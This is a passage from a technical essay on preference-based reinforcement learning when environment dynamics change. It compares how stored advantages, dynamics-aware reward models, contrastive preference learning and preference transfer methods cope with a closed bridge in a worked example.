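The first concerns gambles. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. Someone who judges outcomes and never makes mistakes will rank the winning clip first, the safe one second and the losing one third for either prize, so the ranking doesn't reveal the prize's size. Skalse and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2022 analysis by assuming that people compare whole distributions of outcomes. Mistakes can also reveal the size in principle, because people make fewer of them when the difference between outcomes is larger. Under the logistic model, though, a person would mistakenly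 prefer the safe clip to the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons for a prize of 11 and once in 8,100 for a prize of 9. No one could collect enough answers to measure those rates. An agent facing changed odds needs to know the size of the prize, so comparisons of extreme outcomes are of little use to it.

The second case arises when both clips in a pair have the same number of steps. Adding a constant to the reward for every step then doesn't change any prediction, so a penalty of one point per step fits the answers as well as a bonus of one point per step. With the bonus, however, the agent would choose the longest route to the goal. Comparing complete routes of different lengths solves this, as does fixing the reward after the goal at zero and including those steps in the comparisons.

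The third, narrower case concerns one-step clips. They contain no information about the discount factor under the partial return model, so the learner has to get it from another source.

### Why the agent cannot plan around a stored advantage

Ordinary preference learning stores one score for each state and action and doesn't reinterpret old answers when the dynamics change. If the scores are advantages from the old dynamics, the agent keeps choosing the closed bridge even if it plans again.

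A theorem in the 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues explains why this holds beyond the example. If the highest reward in every state is 0, an action is optimal exactly when its reward is 0. This is because no route can earn more than 0 in total, and the agent can always earn 0 by choosing a zero-reward action at every step. The highest optimal advantage in every state is 0 by definition, so using optimal advantages as rewards preserves the optimal policies.

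The proof doesn't depend on the transition dynamics, so an agent that treats the exact old advantages as rewards will choose the actions that were best under the old dynamics, whatever the new dynamics are and however well it plans.

The old dynamics enter through the expected value of the next state. With no discounting, the advantage is

A_old(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ T_old(s' | s, a) V_old(s') − V_old(s).

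The agent can avoid this if it stores a score for the transition that actually occurred:

g(s, a, s') = r(s, a) + V_old(s') − V_old(s).

The two scores are equal for every transition in the old bridge task because each action had only one possible result. They differ once a step forward from B leads onto the detour. V_old is −1 at B and −5 at the start of the detour, which is five steps from the goal, so the new transition scores −1 − 5 + 1 = −5. Every other step on the bridge route still scores 0.

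| What the agent stored | Bridge route after the closure | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward of −1 per step | −7 | −4 | Road |
| Old advantage for each state and action | 0 | −2 | Bridge |
| Old advantage with the next state included | −5 | −2 | Road |
| The same, but with an untrained score of 0 for the new transition | 0 | −2 | Bridge |

The third row works because of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. A designer gives every state a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds φ(s') − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. The intermediate potentials cancel along a route, so every route from F to the goal gains the same amount, φ(goal) − φ(F), and the order of the routes stays the same whatever the dynamics are. Here the potential is V_old, and both routes score two points more than under the true reward. The bridge route goes from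 −7 to −5 and the road from −4 to −2.

Knox and colleagues note that Ng and colleagues considered the optimal state value an especially good choice of potential, because it leaves the agent with very little to learn.

It is possible to calculate how far each stored advantage is from a properly shaped reward under the new dynamics:

excess(s, a) = Σ [T_old(s' | s, a) − T_new(s' | s, a)] V_old(s').

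The excess is zero wherever the dynamics stayed the same. At B it is 0 − (−5) = 5, which is how much the stored scores overrate the bridge route. An agent that knows V_old could therefore correct the few scores that the change affected and keep the rest.

Such a repair is easier for the delivery robot with the weakening motor, because the robot has often been at both the top and the bottom of the ramp and doesn't have to guess the value of an unfamiliar state. The old value is −1.1 at the bottom of the ramp and 0 at the top. The chance of failure rises from 10% to 80%, so the excess is 0.7 × 1.1 ≈ 0.8 points per attempt. After the correction, the ramp, which now takes five attempts on average, scores −3.9, and the corridor scores −1.9. The corridor's two-point advantage matches the true difference between five units of time and three.

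At the bridge, the agent may have no old answers about the detour, and it has none about stepping onto the detour from B, because that was impossible before the change. The last row of the table shows what happens if a neural network gives this transition a score of 0. Any score below −2 would lead to the right choice, but the old answers give no reason to expect one that low.

The toll gate example is also a problem for this repair. The second person has the same old advantages as the first, but their V_old is zero everywhere, so the excess is zero and the stored scores are still correct. The agent needs V_old to know whether the scores need correcting, and old answers about decisions don't determine V_old.

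### Small errors that only matter after the change

Real reward models learn advantages imperfectly, and the highest score in a state is rarely exactly 0. As with partial return, adding a constant k to every step doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length, so the answers don't determine k. With the bridge open, the bridge route scores 2k and the road 4k − 2, and the agent chooses correctly for any k below 1. After the closure, the bridge route scores 7k, and the agent chooses the road only if k is below −2/3. For any k between −2/3 and 1, the agent chooses correctly before the change and wrongly after it, so good performance under the old dynamics doesn't show that the reward model will work under new ones.

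Knox and colleagues found a related effect in fixed tasks. They compared two ways of using the learned advantages: treating them as rewards, or simply taking the action with the highest advantage. When advantages are treated as rewards, a loop, meaning a segment that ends in the state where it began, can have a positive or negative total. If any loop's total is positive, the agent can collect reward forever and has no reason to finish. If every loop's total is negative, the agent has to finish to stop losing reward. In 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grid worlds, the two methods performed differently in only 75. In 73 of these, the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which method would do better.

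To fix this, they added steps that begin and end in the final state and earn no reward. This moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. In the bridge example, the added steps would push k towards 0, which is right for the old dynamics but still leads the agent onto the detour.

### Reward models that include the dynamics

Some methods deliberately build knowledge of the dynamics into the reward model. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) introduces REED, which learns to encode each state and action as a vector that can be used to predict a similar encoding of the next state. A linear layer then converts the vector into a reward. Learning to make these predictions requires no human answers, so the model learns from every transition the agent experiences.

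In simulated movement tasks, this greatly improved the results from small numbers of answers. The scores below are averages over training, relative to an agent that learned from the true reward. A program gave all the answers. REED has two versions with different training objectives, and the table shows the better one for each task.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 answers | REED, 50 answers | PEBBLE, 500 answers |
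|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Running | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that REED needs only a tenth as many answers as PEBBLE. By these averages, that is true for four-legged walking but not quite for the other two tasks. The results also depend on the version of REED. The second version scored only 0.31 on four-legged walking with 50 answers, worse than PEBBLE, and the first failed on the robot-arm tasks because it learned to give nearly every state the same description.

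All these experiments kept the dynamics fixed, so what follows is an inference. REED might adapt well, because once it learns that the bridge now leads to the detour, the score for crossing can change without any new answers. But REED also refits its reward layer to the old answers. The states and actions in an old clip of the crossing haven't changed, but the updated model would describe the last action as leading to the detour. The person preferred that clip, so the refit would train the model to reward detours. Keeping the old descriptions for old clips would avoid this.

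### Keeping the dynamics and the reward apart

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, take the opposite approach. Their method, MoP-RL, trains one network to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. To choose an action, it simulates many sequences of actions, scores them with the reward network and generates new sequences similar to the best ones. After several rounds, it takes the first action of the resulting plan and then plans again.

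MoP-RL also uses the simulated sequences as the clips that people compare. The early rounds contain poor plans and the later ones good plans, so the clips are varied, and the agent never has to carry them out. MoP-RL selects the pairs for which people's answers should give the most information about the reward.

In a simple maze with 60 answers, MoP-RL reached the goal in every test after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200. With two imperfect demonstrations, MoP-RL needed 18 runs. When the agent saw only images and training used 1,000 answers, MoP-RL succeeded in 25% of tests without demonstrations and 68.8% with ten, but PEBBLE never succeeded.

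These numbers don't include the experience needed to learn the dynamics. In the simple maze, MoP-RL first collected 1,000 trajectories for its prediction network, whereas PEBBLE used 150 for its initial exploration. In total, MoP-RL needed about three times as much experience as PEBBLE. Liu and colleagues argue that the extra experience is worthwhile because one dynamics model can serve many users with different preferences. In a changing environment, however, the dynamics model goes out of date, and it is the part that takes the most experience to learn. If only one transition has changed, the agent may be able to correct the model after a single trip.

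Once it has done so, it can simulate the detour and ask the person to compare the new seven-step route with the four-step road, without making another trip. This gives MoP-RL an advantage over methods that can only ask about recorded behaviour. But the quality of the questions depends on the accuracy of the dynamics model, and an agent that hasn't noticed the closure would keep showing people a crossing that no longer exists.

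Separate networks also don't guarantee that knowledge stays separate. MoP-RL assumes partial return, so its reward network can still learn old advantages from people who judge by regret. In the mazes, the reward depended only on the state, but this restriction doesn't help at the fork. The network could give the first state on the road a score of −2, which would have the same effect as storing that score for the action. A program that never made mistakes answered the questions, so the experiments don't show how answers from real people would affect the reward network.

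### Keeping only a policy

Contrastive preference learning (CPL), the method that Hejna and colleagues propose, doesn't learn a reward at all. It assumes that people judge by regret and that the best policy involves some randomness, as it does in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent also gains from keeping its options open. In that framework, the optimal advantage and the optimal policy determine each other:

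A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s),

where α controls the amount of randomness. CPL puts the right-hand side into the regret model and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's answers. A segment scores well if the policy would have been likely to choose the actions in it. With unlimited answers, the method finds the optimal policy without any planning or trial and error.

In five of six robot-arm tasks with simulated answers based on regret, CPL did better than a method that learns a reward first. When policies worked from images, CPL trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters. Results with real human answers were mixed. On one hopping dataset, CPL scored 109.1 and the reward-based method 88.6, but on one walking dataset, CPL scored 48.3 and the reward-based method 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed a fixed set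 of rules instead of judging by regret.

CPL is efficient because it keeps only what the agent needs to act under the current dynamics. With α = 1, a policy learned from the old bridge answers takes the bridge 88% of the time. The policy contains no penalty per step, so the agent can't use it to calculate a new route after the bridge closes. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned policy is always optimal for some reward function. But answers from the person who counts steps and the person who avoids the toll would produce the same policy, so the agent can't tell which reward function to plan with.

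This also applies to DPO, which Hejna and colleagues show is a special case of CPL with one-step segments that start in the same state. NS-DPO can give an old answer less weight, but it can't reinterpret the answer under new dynamics. An agent that uses either method should therefore keep the original clips and answers so that it can fit a reward to them later if needed.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn, from demonstrations rather than comparisons, a reward that will still work in a new environment. Its transferable version splits the learned score into a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term of the form γφ(s') − φ(s), then discards the shaping term. This addresses the cause of the trouble at the bridge, because V_old should end up in the discarded term. But the cost per step and the toll can both be written as rewards that depend only on the state,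 so the restriction doesn't determine which of them the person cares about. The method needs a task whose states are connected in a way that rules out such alternatives.

### Transferring answers to new tasks and robots

Recent work has tested whether human answers from one task can help with another that has different dynamics. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 human answers for each of several simulated robot tasks and used them to train an agent on a new task for which it had no human answers. The tasks differed in goals as well as dynamics, and sometimes in the type of robot.

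PrefO2O assumes that some preferences carry over, such as a liking for efficient movements and steady handling of objects. It represents each pair of clips by the difference between them, compressed into a form that looks similar across tasks. In the new task, it matches each pair to the old pairs with the most similar differences and copies their labels. A copied label gets more weight if the matched old answers agree and if the new pair resembles the old data. PrefO2O also initializes the new reward model from the old one.

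Wang and colleagues report that the agent did about as well as one trained on correct labels for the new task, and sometimes better. When the old answers came from a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Two other methods did much worse. One, an earlier transfer method called PEARL (unrelated to the other two of that name), matches raw states and actions. The other asks a vision-language model to judge images of the robot. When the robot changed, the accuracy of their labels dropped to a small fraction of its earlier level.

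The meta-learning method of Hejna and Sadigh also did poorly, even with 100 human answers on the new task. It had learned from only 100 answers on each of three earlier tasks, compared with about ten thousand answers across ten tasks in its original tests. A method that adapts to a new task from few answers may still need many from earlier tasks, which limits its use for an agent whose whole database comes from one person.

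These results are encouraging about general preferences, but copying labels could fail at the fork. A new pair of one-step clips, one entering the bridge and one entering the road, looks exactly like an old pair, so PrefO2O would copy the old preference for the bridge. It would also give the copied label a high weight, because the old answers mostly agree and the pair closely resembles the old data. The confidence weights guard against unfamiliar behaviour, but here only the consequences of familiar behaviour have changed.

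Longer clips should help. If one clip shows the whole seven-step bridge route and the other shows the four-step road, the most similar old pairs are probably other comparisons of a long route with a short one, such as the footpath and the road, so the copied label would correctly favour the road. An agent that expects its environment to change therefore has a reason to collect some comparisons of complete routes early.
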